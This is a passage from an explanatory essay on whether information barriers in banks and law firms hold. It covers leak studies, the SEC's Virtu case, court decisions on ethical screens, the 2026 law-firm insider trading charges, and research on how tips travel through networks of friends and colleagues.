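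Other researchers studied different secrets and different recipients. Irvine, Lipson and Puckett (2007) found that institutions bought unusually heavily in the days before analysts published their first "buy" recommendation on a company. Regulators feared this kind of preview from Goldman's huddles. Massa and Rehman (2008) found that mutual funds increased their holdings in companies that had borrowed from a bank in the same group, and benefited from doing so. Tim Mooney (2022) found that traders in the same group as a takeover target's adviser tried to profit by holding the target's shares before the announcement.

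The results of Mooney and of Massa and Rehman conflict most directly with the shekel study, because they too concern affiliated firms. Their information was about companies, which is more valuable and stays useful longer than knowledge of a currency order. A group's funds may also favour its clients for innocent reasons. For instance, a fund manager may rely on the bank's published research, and the bank may give the closest coverage to companies whose business it wants. Comparing the same fund before and after the bank learned something, as the German study did with lenders, would help to rule this out. Such preferences matter less in currency trading, because everyone can trade the same few currencies.

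A study that looks only at share trades would miss trading in options. Bittner and colleagues found that advisers did not buy shares in takeover targets, but they cite a 2019 study by Lowry, Rossi and Zhu with evidence suggesting that advisers used their information to trade options. An option lets the holder buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, so a small sum can bring a large profit if the price jumps.

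Some of the largest estimates come from the most unusual data, the reports that company insiders must file with the SEC when they trade. Avci and colleagues used these reports and treated banks as insiders of the companies they advised. The banks earned over 25 percent more than the market on these trades, and over 40 percent more from 2002 on. But US law requires such reports mainly from directors, officers and shareholders with more than 10 percent of a company, so the banks that appear in them are probably not typical. A bank with a stake that large may also have influenced how the company performed.

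The age of the data also explains some of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues list nine earlier studies, none of which used data from after 2013. Eight found leaks and one, by Griffin and colleagues, did not. Banks may have improved their barriers since 2013, but the German leak lasted until 2017, and Morgan Stanley's syndicate desk was leaking information about block trades until August 2021, well into the period of the shekel data. Kondor and Pintér (2022), also using data from after the crisis reforms, found that funds did better when their affiliated dealers traded more with well-connected clients. This suggests that some of what dealers learned from those clients reached the funds, the flow that Lee and colleagues did not find.

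### A barrier that existed on paper

Barriers can hold on average across a market while one firm's barrier fails. The US brokerage firm Virtu Americas carried out orders for large institutional investors and also traded for its own profit. It told customers that barriers kept their information from its proprietary traders. In September 2023 the SEC sued the firm and its parent company, alleging that from January 2018 to April 2019 almost anyone at Virtu Americas or its affiliates could look up customers' completed trades in a database. According to the SEC (2023), anyone could get in with one of two generic logins, which employees widely knew and often shared.

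The database held the customer's name, the security, the price and volume, and whether the customer had bought or sold. The trades were already complete, but big investors often spread an order over several days. The SEC pointed out that a proprietary trader who saw an institution buying all day could guess that it would keep buying, and could buy ahead of its remaining orders. The SEC did not allege that any trader had done this.

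Virtu Financial (2023), the parent company, called the access "hypothetical". It said the gap arose while the firm was moving a newly acquired business onto a common database, and that other controls reduced the risk. It also said it had found the problem itself and told SEC staff about it during a routine examination in 2019, and that none of the more than 30,000 documents it had handed over showed improper access or use. It suggested that the SEC was retaliating for the firm's criticism of proposed market rules.

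The shared passwords weaken Virtu's strongest point, that there was no evidence of misuse. When many people use one login, an access log doesn't show which of them used it. Trading records could still have exposed a proprietary trader who regularly bought ahead of a customer, but a few well-judged trades would be hard to tell from luck. The lack of evidence favours Virtu, but it doesn't establish that nobody looked at customer data.

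According to Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025), Virtu identified the deficiencies in August 2018, but the SEC alleged that it did not correct them until April 2019. On that timeline, the deficiencies were still uncorrected in the year from which Lee and colleagues date active enforcement, and during the first months of their shekel data. The SEC sued more than four years after the fix.

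In August 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the case, ruling that the SEC's allegations could amount to a violation if proved. Lawyers for both sides agreed at the hearing that there were no earlier court decisions on point about Section 15(g), according to the National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025). The duty was then 36 years old, and the SEC had mostly enforced it through settlements.

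This case ended in a settlement too. On 2 December 2025 the court entered a judgment ordering Virtu Americas to pay $2.5 million and forbidding it to violate Section 15(g) again. The firm neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025) records that the agency dropped all its other claims, including those against the parent company and the claim that Virtu had misled customers about its barriers. No court therefore decided whether Virtu's description of its barriers was false, or whether a database with two shared passwords fell short of what the law requires.

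## Ethical screens in law firms

Law firms often put up ethical screens in a hurry, because a lawyer has just arrived from another firm knowing an opponent's secrets.

Wendy Fleishman spent more than seven years at the law firm Skadden, much of it defending the insurer MetLife. In 1999 she worked over 1,800 hours for MetLife on almost fifty matters. In January 2001 she joined the New York office of Lieff Cabraser, which soon afterwards sued MetLife for sex discrimination. Fleishman stayed off the case, but at Skadden she had interviewed managers with authority over some of the plaintiffs, and what she knew could help her new colleagues cross-examine them. MetLife asked the federal court in New York to remove the whole firm from the case, and in March 2002 the judge did so (Simon, *Can Screens Cure Conflicts in New York?*, 2002). The judge cited a "continuing danger" that Fleishman would pass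 something on by accident, but did not find that she had done so.

### The presumption of shared confidences

If the old and new matters are closely related, a court in such a case assumes that the lawyer learned the former client's confidences and that she has shared them with her new colleagues or will do so. The whole firm then shares her conflict and has to withdraw. The federal appeals court in New York justified this in 1976 by citing "the peculiarly close relationship existing among legal partners" (quoted in Minkoff, Lockhart and Syracuse, 2025, *Attorney Professional Forum*).

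The presumption helps a client who cannot see inside the other firm. Without it, MetLife would have had to prove that a conversation took place that only its opponents could have witnessed, and perhaps to reveal the secret to show that it mattered.

In some places the presumption was irrebuttable, meaning that no evidence could overcome it. California long applied this rule to lawyers moving between private firms, so the new firm could avoid disqualification only with the former client's written consent (Hager 2017, *Avoiding Disqualification with Effective Ethical Screening*). Where the presumption is rebuttable, the firm may try to prove that no confidential information has passed or will pass, and the screen is its main evidence.

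### Prince Jefri and KPMG

The leading English decision, the House of Lords' *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), concerned accountants. Prince Jefri, the youngest brother of the Sultan of Brunei, had for many years chaired the agency that invests the country's reserves. KPMG had audited the agency since 1983. Between 1996 and 1998 its forensic accountants also worked for the prince himself on a lawsuit, under the code name Project Lucy. They interviewed witnesses, drafted subpoenas, prepared ideas for cross-examination, and learned what the prince owned, where it was and which companies held it. KPMG assigned 168 staff to his work, for about £4.6 million.

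That work had ended by the middle of May 1998. In July, Brunei asked KPMG to trace and help recover large sums that had left the agency's funds. In this assignment, called Project Gemma, KPMG was working against the prince. The firm neither told him nor asked for his consent, reasoning that he was no longer a client.

KPMG began building a barrier on 3 July. It staffed the new project with people who confirmed that they held none of the prince's confidential information. They worked mostly in Brunei, or in a restricted room in a different London building from the forensic accountants. KPMG gave the project its own file servers and deleted Project Lucy's electronic records, while its solicitors held the paper ones. The solicitors also questioned the staff of both projects. Of those who had worked for the prince, 146 confirmed that they had not discussed confidential matters outside the team.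 Another 23 had left the firm and could not be traced.

KPMG conceded that the court should treat it like a firm of solicitors, because its accountants had done much of what litigation lawyers do. Lord Millett, who gave the main speech, set out the test, and the High Court quoted the central passages in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999). A firm must keep its former client's secrets, and taking every reasonable precaution is not enough. The former client must show that the firm holds his confidential information and that it may be relevant to a matter in which the new client's interests are opposed to his. The burden then shifts to the firm to show there is no risk of the information reaching the people who act for the new client. *Conflicts of Duty with former Client* records that the risk must be real, not "fanciful or theoretical", but "need not be substantial".

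Lord Millett took the standard of proof from a Canadian case, which had required convincing evidence of "all reasonable measures", but he replaced "all reasonable" with "effective". His test is stricter than the Australian rule that protected Citigroup, under which the bank needed only arrangements that could reasonably be expected to work.

The House of Lords barred KPMG from continuing with Project Gemma, although nobody had proved a leak. Lord Millett thought it very hard to prevent unwitting disclosure when so many people were involved and staff moved between each team and other projects. He also held that an effective barrier should be an established part of a firm's structure. KPMG had created this one for Project Gemma, inside its forensic accounting department, and relied on sworn statements from the staff concerned to prove that it worked.

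The number of people matters because each one adds possible conversations. Up to about 130 people who had worked for the prince were still at KPMG but not on Project Gemma, which employed about 50, so up to about 6,500 pairs of people might have talked. If each pair had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a slip (an invented figure), the chance of at least one slip would be 1 − 0.9999^6,500, or about 48 percent. The real figure may have been much lower, since many of these people would never have met.

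KPMG was "very experienced" in running information barriers, according to CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999). According to Accountancy Age's *Online Extra*, the trial judge, Mr Justice Pumfrey, thought the firm had taken every step one would expect, but that informal conversations were bound to occur. He thought such barriers dealt well with deliberate disclosure but badly with accidental disclosure.

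### How English courts have applied the test

Three months after the Lords gave their reasons, the High Court had to decide on a merger between two accounting firms. Robson Rhodes was helping 659 investors in the Lloyd's insurance market to sue their auditors, Pannell Kerr Forster, when it announced a plan to merge with that firm. Only a handful of Robson Rhodes staff knew the investors' plans, but one investor told the court that "even an innocent answer, or a silence" could give the auditors an advantage. Similarly, the stock exchange suspected that the silence of Citigroup's transport analyst had been a clue to the Patrick bid.

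Mr Justice Laddie refused to make the investors describe how a leak might happen, because nobody can tell in advance how mistakes will be made. He also accepted that a barrier built for the occasion could be good enough if it would work. He let the merger go ahead on condition that the three remaining accountants who had helped the investors did not share premises or have professional contact with anyone on the other side until the lawsuits ended. He did not ban social contact, because he thought a leak at a party was fanciful. This was a guess about how people behave, but a plausible one if they have nothing to gain by talking.

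In *Koch Shipping*, decided in 2002, a solicitor joined the firm that was acting against her former client in an arbitration. She agreed not to discuss the case but refused to work in another office, according to the Litigation Letter's *Duty on changing firms*. The trial judge saw a real risk that she would accidentally disclose something. The Court of Appeal disagreed and thought it fanciful that a solicitor of her skill and integrity would do so, according to *Koch Shipping Inc v Richards Butler (a Firm)*.

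Four years later the same court accepted a screen that had been set up late. Six lawyers who were pursuing an arbitration against the investment bank CAIB had moved to the London office of LeBoeuf, an American firm. LeBoeuf's conflict check missed that the firm had advised CAIB on Russian business in the 1990s, and the incoming lawyers learned of this only from CAIB's solicitors. People already at the firm therefore held CAIB's confidences, and some of them now worked closely with the newcomers.

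CAIB accepted that the newcomers would not get at its files, but it feared an offhand remark or a raised eyebrow. The trial judge ruled that LeBoeuf had "just" succeeded in showing that the risk was theoretical. The old work was several years past and concerned business deals, which he thought less likely to come to mind than a lawsuit. "Above all", he relied on the lawyers' testimony about how they would behave and on promises to the court, which it could enforce through contempt proceedings. LeBoeuf had to put the two groups on different floors, and every April and October it had to repeat the instructions, check the screen and report to CAIB. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in *Gus Consulting GmbH v Leboeuf Lamb Greene & Macrae* (2006), although the appeal judges shared his reservations about the firm's choice to act against a former client.

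The test was the same as in KPMG, but the evidence that could satisfy it had changed. Lord Millett distrusted a barrier that depended on sworn statements from the staff concerned, yet LeBoeuf won largely on such statements. Far fewer people were involved in its case, and nobody challenged the statements.

### The American rules

The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which each state adopts, changes or ignores. Rule 1.0(k) defines screening as isolating a lawyer from any participation in a matter, through the "timely imposition" of procedures that are "reasonably adequate" to protect the information. The association's delegates rejected a proposal in 2002 to let firms screen lateral lawyers without the former client's consent. In 2009 they accepted one. Downey (2011), in *Elements of an Effective Ethics Screen*, sets out what Rule 1.10 has required since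 then:

- The firm isolates the lawyer in good time and protects the former client's information.
- The lawyer receives no part of the fee from the matter.
- The firm promptly sends the former client a written notice that describes the screen, states that the firm and the lawyer are complying, mentions that a tribunal may be able to review it, and promises to answer questions and objections.
- The firm and the lawyer certify their compliance at reasonable intervals if the former client asks in writing, and again when the screen ends.

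New York's highest court was stricter. Charles Arnold, a first-year associate, helped represent Henry Kassis in a property damage case. He took depositions, attended mediation sessions and often spoke to the client. In March 1997 he joined the 26-lawyer firm on the other side. A partner promised to keep the file in her office, put Arnold's office far from hers, forbid him to touch or discuss the file, and hold no meetings about the case in his presence. Two lower courts accepted this screen, but in 1999 the highest court held that it was "inconsequential" because the firm had not shown that Arnold had learned nothing important, and disqualified the firm.

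The same judgment required firms to screen even a lateral lawyer who holds no important confidences, to avoid the appearance of impropriety. Simon points out that New York thus rejected screens for lawyers who held important confidences and required them for lawyers who did not. This makes sense only if the court saw a screen mainly as a way to reassure the public and doubted that it could prevent leaks.

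Other New York courts allowed exceptions. Later in 1999 an appeals court accepted a screen around a divorce lawyer who had advised a husband once, six years earlier, for an hour or two and a fee of $400. The firm had kept no notes. In 2005 the federal appeals court in New York ruled that even unplanned separation could be enough if it actually prevented the sharing of information.

In January 2025 the state changed its rule. According to Minkoff and colleagues, firms may now screen most lateral lawyers, except in litigation where the lawyer played a substantial part in managing the case or had continuing authority over important decisions. They think an associate who had taken a couple of depositions and attended some strategy meetings could probably move. Arnold had done more than that, but a first-year associate rarely runs a case, so his new firm might have a better chance today.

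California first allowed screens in its professional rules in November 2018. A firm may screen a lateral lawyer without the former client's consent only if she took no substantial part in the same or a related matter at her old firm. The California Lawyers Association's *Elements of Effective Ethical Screens* (2021), an ethics opinion that does not bind courts, describes how to build a screen.

Both states therefore exclude the lawyers who know the most from screening. A long record of accepted screens in either state would not show that screens can protect a valuable secret, because the rules mostly don't allow screens for such secrets.

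### What courts look for

Courts weigh much the same conditions in each country, and each condition reflects a belief about how people come to share secrets.

Timing matters because a screen is too late if the lawyer has already given the team important information, as the California opinion notes. Lieff Cabraser formally set up its screen almost two months after Fleishman arrived, although it had known of the conflict well before then. By contrast, the firm in a 2010 Wisconsin case warned its team and blocked access to the files weeks before the new lawyer started. Courts sometimes forgive a delay if they believe no information was shared in the meantime, as they did with LeBoeuf.

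Courts treat a small office as a risk because they expect most leaks to be accidental, and accidents are more common among people who see each other every day. In 2002 a New York court listed the size of the office and the "relative informality of office interaction" among the factors to consider. In 2019 an English judge accepted that small firms' barriers tend to be weaker but refused to assume that they never work, according to Legal Futures' *Small law firms can set up effective 'Chinese walls', says judge*. A firm's large size helps protect a secret that one newcomer holds, but KPMG's case shows that it can also make a secret harder to contain when 168 people hold it.

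Keeping screened lawyers from working with the case team on other matters guards against loyalty and pressure. Fleishman was working on another large lawsuit with one of the two New York lawyers on the MetLife case. People who depend on each other do each other favours, and they talk. The California opinion adds that a screened lawyer who reports to someone on the case may feel obliged to help, while one who supervises the team may pressure it for information or set policies that affect the case. Banks have the same difficulty with managers above the wall. In 2006 California's highest court disqualified an entire government law office, despite its screening efforts, because its head had the conflict.

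The ban on sharing the fee is meant to reduce the financial temptation to breach the screen, but it removes only the direct reward. A screened partner may still take an ordinary share of the firm's profits, including those from the case, and in a firm of twelve partners that share could be large. The ban also doesn't prevent accidental leaks.

The reason for notifying the former client is that a firm may not judge itself strictly. The client has the most to lose, so it has a reason to ask awkward questions, suggest stronger measures and object to apparent breaches. But it can only object to breaches it learns about.

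### Why nobody knows how often screens leak

No one appears to have measured how often ethical screens leak. Researchers have asked lawyers how they handle conflicts. *Everests of the Mundane* (Shapiro 2000) draws on interviews with 128 Illinois firms about how they find, assess and resolve conflicts of interest. *Screen Verité* (Pizzimenti 1997) examines whether the rules on screens match practice in law firms. Interviews can reveal how firms build screens and whether lawyers take them seriously, but they are a poor way to count leaks, because a lawyer who broke a screen has strong reason to hide it, and one who leaked something by accident may not know it.

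When a bank's secret leaks, someone may trade on it and leave a record, but a leaked litigation confidence leaves no such trace. It might lead to a sharper question to a witness or a slightly lower settlement offer, which a clever opponent could have thought of without the leak. Lord Hope observed in KPMG's case that it may be very difficult to prove afterwards how the information got out, who passed it on and what followed, and he saw this as a reason to judge the safeguards in advance.

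That choice partly explains the missing data. Courts decide whether a leak is likely, usually before anyone could show that one had happened. If they disqualify the firm, the screen is never tested, and if they accept the screen, they seldom look at it again.

In principle, a researcher could adapt the comparison used for banks and test whether a firm did better in cases where it had screened a lateral lawyer than in its other cases, and better than similar firms did. But many settlements are confidential, lawsuits differ far more than shares in the same company do, and the sample would leave out cases in which courts distrusted the screen. A firm may also have hired the lawyer because she was good, which would improve its results even without a leak.

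Confidential information can leak before a screen exists. A firm cannot tell whether it needs a screen until it knows which clients a job candidate has worked for, and that information may be confidential. A lawyer who has done only white-collar criminal defence could harm past clients by naming them. Tremblay (2005), in *Migrating Lawyers and the Ethics of Conflict Checking*, found that existing rules supported "surprisingly little" of this sharing, although firms could not hire responsibly without it. He quotes a Chicago hiring partner who said that asking an associate to name past clients would be an ethical breach, but who did not know how else to check for conflicts.

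### Whether a lawyer's promise is enough

Those who trust screens point out that a breach can end a lawyer's career, and that a lawyer who breaks a promise to a court can face contempt proceedings. They also say that without screens, clients lose lawyers they have chosen, lawyers find it harder to change jobs, and litigants try to disqualify their opponents' lawyers as a tactic. McVea (2000), in *Heard it through the Grapevine*, cites a prominent London lawyer's warning that if everyone applied the confidentiality rules literally, "the City would grind to a halt". KPMG's defenders had a similar argument, since only a few firms in the world could have done the Brunei investigation.

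Disqualification can be expensive. An Illinois court removed Winston & Strawn from a case after the firm hired an associate with a conflict. The firm had put in more than 10,000 hours and, according to Tremblay, lost most or all of its fees. The risk of such a loss gives firms a strong reason to build good screens early, but also a reason to keep quiet about a broken one. The California committee believed that a firm would have to tell the affected clients about a breach, but it found no California authority that directly discussed the question.

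Sceptics object that the former client has to take the firm's word, as CAIB's lawyer argued against LeBoeuf. An Australian judge, quoted by McVea, called the barriers "relatively novel and porous". One American appeals court has asked for "objective and verifiable evidence" that a screen works, and firms can provide some. The order in the Robson Rhodes case let the investors send an independent auditor to inspect the firm's computers, at the firm's expense if the auditor found a breach. Firms can also log every attempt to open a screened file. But these checks cover only documents, and CAIB had already conceded that its documents were safe.

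The two sides are partly arguing about different leaks. A sanction can deter a lawyer from deliberately passing on a secret, at least if there is some chance of discovery, but not from revealing one by accident. An honest promise to avoid accidents is only as reliable as the lawyer's memory and care. Still, a lawyer who knows which case to avoid has a simpler task than Morgan Stanley's syndicate desk, which had to talk to investors to do its job. Her screen resembles the barrier between currency dealers and their affiliated funds, which the dealers and funds could both respect without losing any business.

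A litigation secret is also harder to sell than a takeover secret. Usually only the opponent wants it, and the opponent's lawyers would risk their own careers by using it. The lawyers accused in 2026 of passing on deal secrets owed their clients the same duty of confidentiality, but any trader could have profited from what they knew.

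## Tips to friends, family and classmates: the 2026 law-firm cases

On 6 May 2026 federal prosecutors in Boston unsealed charges against thirty people over trading on takeover secrets from several of the largest US law firms. The case centres on Nicolo Nourafchan, a corporate associate who had worked at Sidley Austin, Latham & Watkins and Goodwin Procter. Prosecutors allege that he opened files on deals he did not work on, passed what he read to people he knew in return for a share of their profits, and recruited other lawyers as sources. He has pleaded not guilty.

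The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, announced charges in *Thirty Individuals Charged in Global Insider Trading Scheme* (2026), alleging trading ahead of nearly thirty deals over ten years, with profits in the tens of millions of dollars. The SEC's *Complaint* (2026), filed the same day against 21 people, covers about a dozen deals between 2018 and 2024 and profits in the millions. The two accounts are consistent because the prosecutors also charged overseas traders and included earlier deals.

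### Files on other lawyers' deals

In one of the SEC's examples, Johnson & Johnson was secretly negotiating in July 2020 to buy the drug company Momenta. Nourafchan's firm represented Momenta and code-named the deal Project Mars, but Nourafchan was not on the team. The SEC alleges that on 14 July he opened a draft merger agreement, a timeline and a signing checklist, and that he returned to the files several times until early August. On 16 July he messaged a childhood friend, Gavryel Silverstein, that he looked forward to "learning", which the SEC interprets as code for passing on inside information. Momenta's shares rose 69 percent when the companies announced the deal on 19 August. Six people further down the chain of tips allegedly made a total of about $89,000.

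Nourafchan allegedly did the same at his next firm with the takeovers of SailPoint, iRobot and Momentive. Prosecutors allege that he viewed the iRobot files on 7 June 2022 while on a leave of absence. The SEC also alleges that he opened them that day but does not mention the leave.

According to the SEC, Nourafchan told Gabriel Gershowitz, a college friend and fellow takeover lawyer, in 2018 that he searched his firm's document system for key words and opened documents in preview or read-only mode to leave as little trace as possible. This account probably depends on the word of Gershowitz, who is now cooperating with prosecutors. But Nourafchan's activity in later years did leave some trace, because the SEC can list particular documents and the dates he viewed them.

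Access logs could have been more useful at these firms than at Mizuho, where staff used the system as intended. A firm can spot an associate reading the signing checklist for someone else's deal by comparing the file's readers with the list of lawyers on the deal. Neither the SEC nor the prosecutors say whether the firms made that comparison. FindLaw takes the charges as a warning to firms to restrict live deal files, noting the alleged access by lawyers who were on leave, about to depart or in other offices.

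Firms keep files open so that lawyers can borrow wording from earlier deals and help colleagues at short notice. But ethical screens alone protect clients only from lawyers the firm already has reason to worry about, and Nourafchan had no known conflict on these deals. The code names also helped little, because they can hide a company's name from someone who glances at a list of files but not from someone who opens the merger agreement.

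Tighter limits on file access would not have stopped the alleged leak about Enstar, an insurance group, because Gershowitz's firm had assigned him to the deal. The SEC alleges that he told Nourafchan and their college friend Robert Yadgarov about the deal in the spring of 2024, and that in July Nourafchan read documents about it on Gershowitz's computer and on paper at Gershowitz's apartment. The firm's records show that Gershowitz's account opened the merger agreement that month, which was part of his job.

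The authorities have not accused any of the law firms of wrongdoing. Section 15(g) covers brokerage firms, not law firms. The indictments describe the firms as victims, and the firms that commented called the alleged conduct a breach of trust or of their policies.

### Whom the tips reached

Many of the people in the case knew each other long before the alleged tips. The table shows the main paths the authorities describe. Rows with no plea listed are allegations only.

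| From | To | Tie | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gershowitz | Nourafchan and Yadgarov | College friends | Gershowitz pleaded guilty; the others pleaded not guilty |
| A lawyer at Wachtell Lipton | Nourafchan | Law-school classmates | Alleged; the Wachtell lawyer is not charged |
| Nourafchan | Yadgarov, a personal injury lawyer | College friends | Both pleaded not guilty |
| Nourafchan or Yadgarov | A partner in a technology company | College friends | Alleged |
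| Nourafchan or Yadgarov | Silverstein, an insurance adjuster | Silverstein grew up with Nourafchan | Alleged |
| Silverstein | Three brothers and another insurance adjuster | Relatives by marriage | Alleged |
| One of the three brothers, a doctor | A physician's assistant and a podiatrist | Worked at the same healthcare centre | Alleged |
| Nourafchan | Lorenzo Nourafchan, who ran an accounting firm | Brothers | Both pleaded not guilty |
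| Lorenzo Nourafchan | His hairdresser | Client and stylist | Alleged |
| The hairdresser | The owner of an insurance company | Friends | Alleged |

The tie with Yadgarov went back to George Washington University, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Willkie Lawyer Pleaded Guilty in M&A Insider-Trading Case* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Elite M&A Lawyers Fed Massive Insider-Trading Ring, US Says* (2026) reports that the Wachtell lawyer had been at Yale with Nourafchan. Wachtell had advised on deals in 2014 and 2019 that appear in one of the indictments.

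These ties could have assured a tipper that the other person would keep quiet and pay him. He had to rely on trust for payment because no court would enforce the agreement. Even old friends could be slow to pay. The SEC quotes messages in which Nourafchan spent more than two weeks after the Momenta announcement chasing Silverstein for payment, until Silverstein sent him a picture of a $9,765 transfer to a third party. Gershowitz was due $30,000 for Enstar but received less, because Yadgarov deducted money he had lent Gershowitz to renovate an apartment.

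A tipper also loses control of the information once the tippee tells someone else. Lorenzo Nourafchan allegedly told his hairdresser not to trade, to avoid being caught himself. The hairdresser bought 100 iRobot shares anyway and made $1,466. The hairdresser also told his friend in the insurance business, who made $733,433, about 43 percent of the $1.7 million the SEC attributes to its defendants' trades in iRobot.

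The SEC gives approximate profits for 16 traders across all the deals in its complaint, totaling about $5.8 million. The hairdresser's friend and an insurance adjuster in Florida account for $4.2 million of this. Both were three links from Nourafchan on the iRobot deal. The adjuster allegedly heard of it from his brother-in-law, who had heard of it from Silverstein. A firm that checked only the trading of Nourafchan's own friends and relatives would have missed them both.

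The tips correctly conveyed that someone was about to buy the company, but the details became less reliable further along the chain. One trader asked why iRobot's deal had come a week early and at $61 a share instead of $65. SailPoint's announcement also surprised some of the group. Silverstein had wired $10,000 to the doctor to invest for him, but the money had not arrived when the news came out.

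Tips could also travel quickly. According to the SEC, Nourafchan and Silverstein exchanged messages and spoke by phone late on 9 March 2023, and nine people bought shares or options in Momentive the next day. The first two placed their orders at 8:31 a.m., and one of them was, by the SEC's account, four links from Nourafchan in the chain of tips. Momentive announced its takeover after the market closed on 13 March, and its shares rose about 20 percent the next day.

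The group allegedly used prepaid phones and a code that referred to a takeover announcement as an airline flight or a rabbi's surgery. A search for a company's name would miss these phrases, as it would miss the Morgan Stanley employee's question about winter jackets. Prosecutors also describe meetings at which people switched off their devices or left them elsewhere. Investigators could still see who had called whom, and how soon afterwards someone had bought shares.

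### What has been admitted

Gershowitz, who had worked at Weil, Gotshal & Manges and at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, pleaded guilty in February 2025, more than a year before the case became public. Prosecutors have agreed to recommend a two-year sentence. As of May 2026, the court had scheduled his sentencing for November, after several postponements at the government's request. Eight other people had pleaded guilty and were cooperating.

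At least one trader has pleaded guilty. Arya Bolurfrushan, who founded an AI company in Abu Dhabi and previously worked at Goldman Sachs, admitted conspiring to commit securities fraud, according to ABA Journal's *AI startup founder pleads guilty to receiving insider tips from BigLaw lawyers*. His plea agreement provides for two years in prison and the repayment of $954,496. Prosecutors say Nourafchan and Yadgarov tipped him. People at both ends of the alleged chain have therefore admitted crimes, which is stronger evidence than trading patterns alone. But a cooperating witness has a reason to give prosecutors a useful account, and a guilty plea binds only the person who makes it.

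On 1 June fifteen defendants, including both Nourafchan brothers and Yadgarov, pleaded not guilty, Muyskens (2026) reported in *M&A Atty, Others Deny Roles In BigLaw Insider Trading Ring*. Prosecutors said they had about 15 terabytes of material, and the judge gave them until 27 July to begin handing it over. A lawyer for the Florida insurance adjuster told reporters that "evidence is more important than press releases", according to Raymond (2026) in *Lawyers, others plead not guilty to massive US insider trading scheme*.

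The parties were still disputing documents in mid-November. Law360's *Goodwin Taps Simpson Thacher For Inside Trading Docs Fight* reports that Goodwin, as an alleged victim, had hired Simpson Thacher to oppose Nourafchan's request for records. The filings are redacted, and no jury has yet heard the evidence about Nourafchan.

### The Cravath document specialist

On 12 November 2026 the authorities arrested Chetram Balli, a 54-year-old document processing specialist who had worked at the New York law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore since 1989. Prosecutors in Brooklyn allege that he traded ahead of at least five of the firm's deals and made more than $70,000, as Robert (2026) reported in *Former Cravath employee charged with insider trading*. Balli typed and revised legal documents and filed clients' papers with the SEC, so he received some confidential information as part of his job.

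The first alleged trade was in May 2025, when Balli bought about 14,900 shares in the software company E2open, which he had never owned before. According to Colliander (2026), in *Han såg miljardaffärerna först*, a report for the Swedish news site Realtid, Cravath's client WiseTech offered to buy E2open at a 28 percent premium less than two weeks later, and Balli sold all his shares two days after the announcement, making $14,978. He lost money on some other trades, including one ahead of Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. That deal ended a long public bidding contest, so the share price may already have reflected much of what he allegedly knew.

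Balli allegedly bought for himself, unlike Nourafchan and Gershowitz, and Colliander's account mentions no tippee. Each person a tipper tells can confess, ask for payment or tell others. Someone who trades for himself avoids those risks and needs only a secret and a brokerage account. Keeping employees apart doesn't prevent this, because no second employee is involved. A firm has to limit who handles the secret or check employees' own trading.

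In 2017 the SEC accused a law-firm insider of both trading on clients' secrets and tipping a neighbour, for a combined profit of more than $1 million.

Cravath told Reuters that nobody had accused the firm of wrongdoing. Balli no longer works there, and by 13 November he was discussing a plea, according to Law360's *Ex-Cravath Staffer In Plea Talks After Insider Trading Charge*. The charges remain allegations unless he admits them or a jury convicts him.

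### What prosecuted networks look like

One case cannot show whether tips usually travel through friends and relatives. For *Information Networks* (2017), Kenneth Ahern, a finance professor, assembled a larger sample from the documents of insider-trading cases that the SEC and the US Justice Department filed between 2009 and 2013. He recorded who had tipped whom, how they knew each other and what they traded. The sample contains 183 networks, with 622 traders and 1,139 tips.

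About 23 percent of the pairs of tippers and tippees were relatives, 35 percent friends and 35 percent business associates. The categories overlap, since a colleague can also be a friend, and the documents did not describe every relationship. On average, a tip started with a corporate executive and reached a professional investor, such as a fund manager, after about three links. The traders earned an average return of 35 percent over 21 days.

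The Boston case partly resembles this pattern. It involves friends, relatives and colleagues, and the two largest profits in the SEC's complaint went to people three links from Nourafchan. But those people worked in insurance, not fund management, and the original source was a lawyer rather than an executive of one of the companies.

Ahern's figures describe the leaks that investigators found, and some kinds of leak are easier to find than others. An SEC unit that uses data tools to look for suspicious trades found the case of Anthony Viggiano, a financial analyst who allegedly tipped two close friends about coming deals while working at two financial institutions. A New York court entered a judgment against him with his consent in October 2025, according to the SEC (2025). A search that starts from suspicious trading will find large, well-timed purchases more easily than small or unsuccessful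 ones, so the average return on all insider trading is probably below 35 percent. Such a search could easily have missed the German banks' small, well-timed trades.

Selection can distort the shares of friends, relatives and colleagues too. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 tips pass between relatives and 100 between colleagues. A sudden series of calls between cousins, followed by a payment, attracts attention, and investigators find 20 of the relatives' tips. Colleagues talk every day, so a call between them looks normal, and investigators find only 5 of their tips. Court records would then contain four times as many tips between relatives as between colleagues, although the two were equally common. The bias could go the other way if firms monitor calls at work but nobody monitors conversations at home.

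Court records are also little help in judging how risky a particular friendship is. Even if most tips pass between people who are close, few close relationships may carry one. Suppose that 10,000 deal lawyers each have 20 close friends and relatives, and that every tip passes through one of 100 of these 200,000 relationships. Only one close relationship in 2,000 would then carry a tip. An employer deciding whether to worry about its employees' friendships would need that rate, which cannot be calculated from prosecutions alone.

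### Shared background or shared information

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying everyone who has a certain kind of tie, whether or not they were prosecuted. School ties are convenient to study because official biographies usually name the schools people attended. But people who went to the same university may make similar trades without speaking to each other, because they learned the same methods, live in the same cities or understand the same industries.

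In *Sell-Side School Ties* (2010), Lauren Cohen, Andrea Frazzini and Christopher Malloy compared analysts' recommendations on companies whose senior officers had attended the same university as the analyst with recommendations on other companies. A portfolio that bought the shares connected analysts recommended and sold short those that only unconnected analysts recommended would have earned 6.6 percent a year over the whole period.

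The SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure, which took effect in October 2000, helped to show whether the analysts were better informed or merely similar to the executives. It requires US companies that give important unpublished information to analysts or investors to give it to the public as well. The return from school ties was 9.36 percent a year before the rule and close to zero afterwards. In Britain, where the rules on selective disclosure did not change in this way, the advantage continued.

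The result suggests that executives had been giving information to connected analysts. If those analysts had done better because they understood their former classmates' way of thinking, the rule should have made little difference, since they had still gone to the same universities. The comparison with Britain also makes it less likely that the technology crash, which began in 2000, explains the change, but it can't rule out every other difference between the two countries in those years, including the 2003 research settlement.

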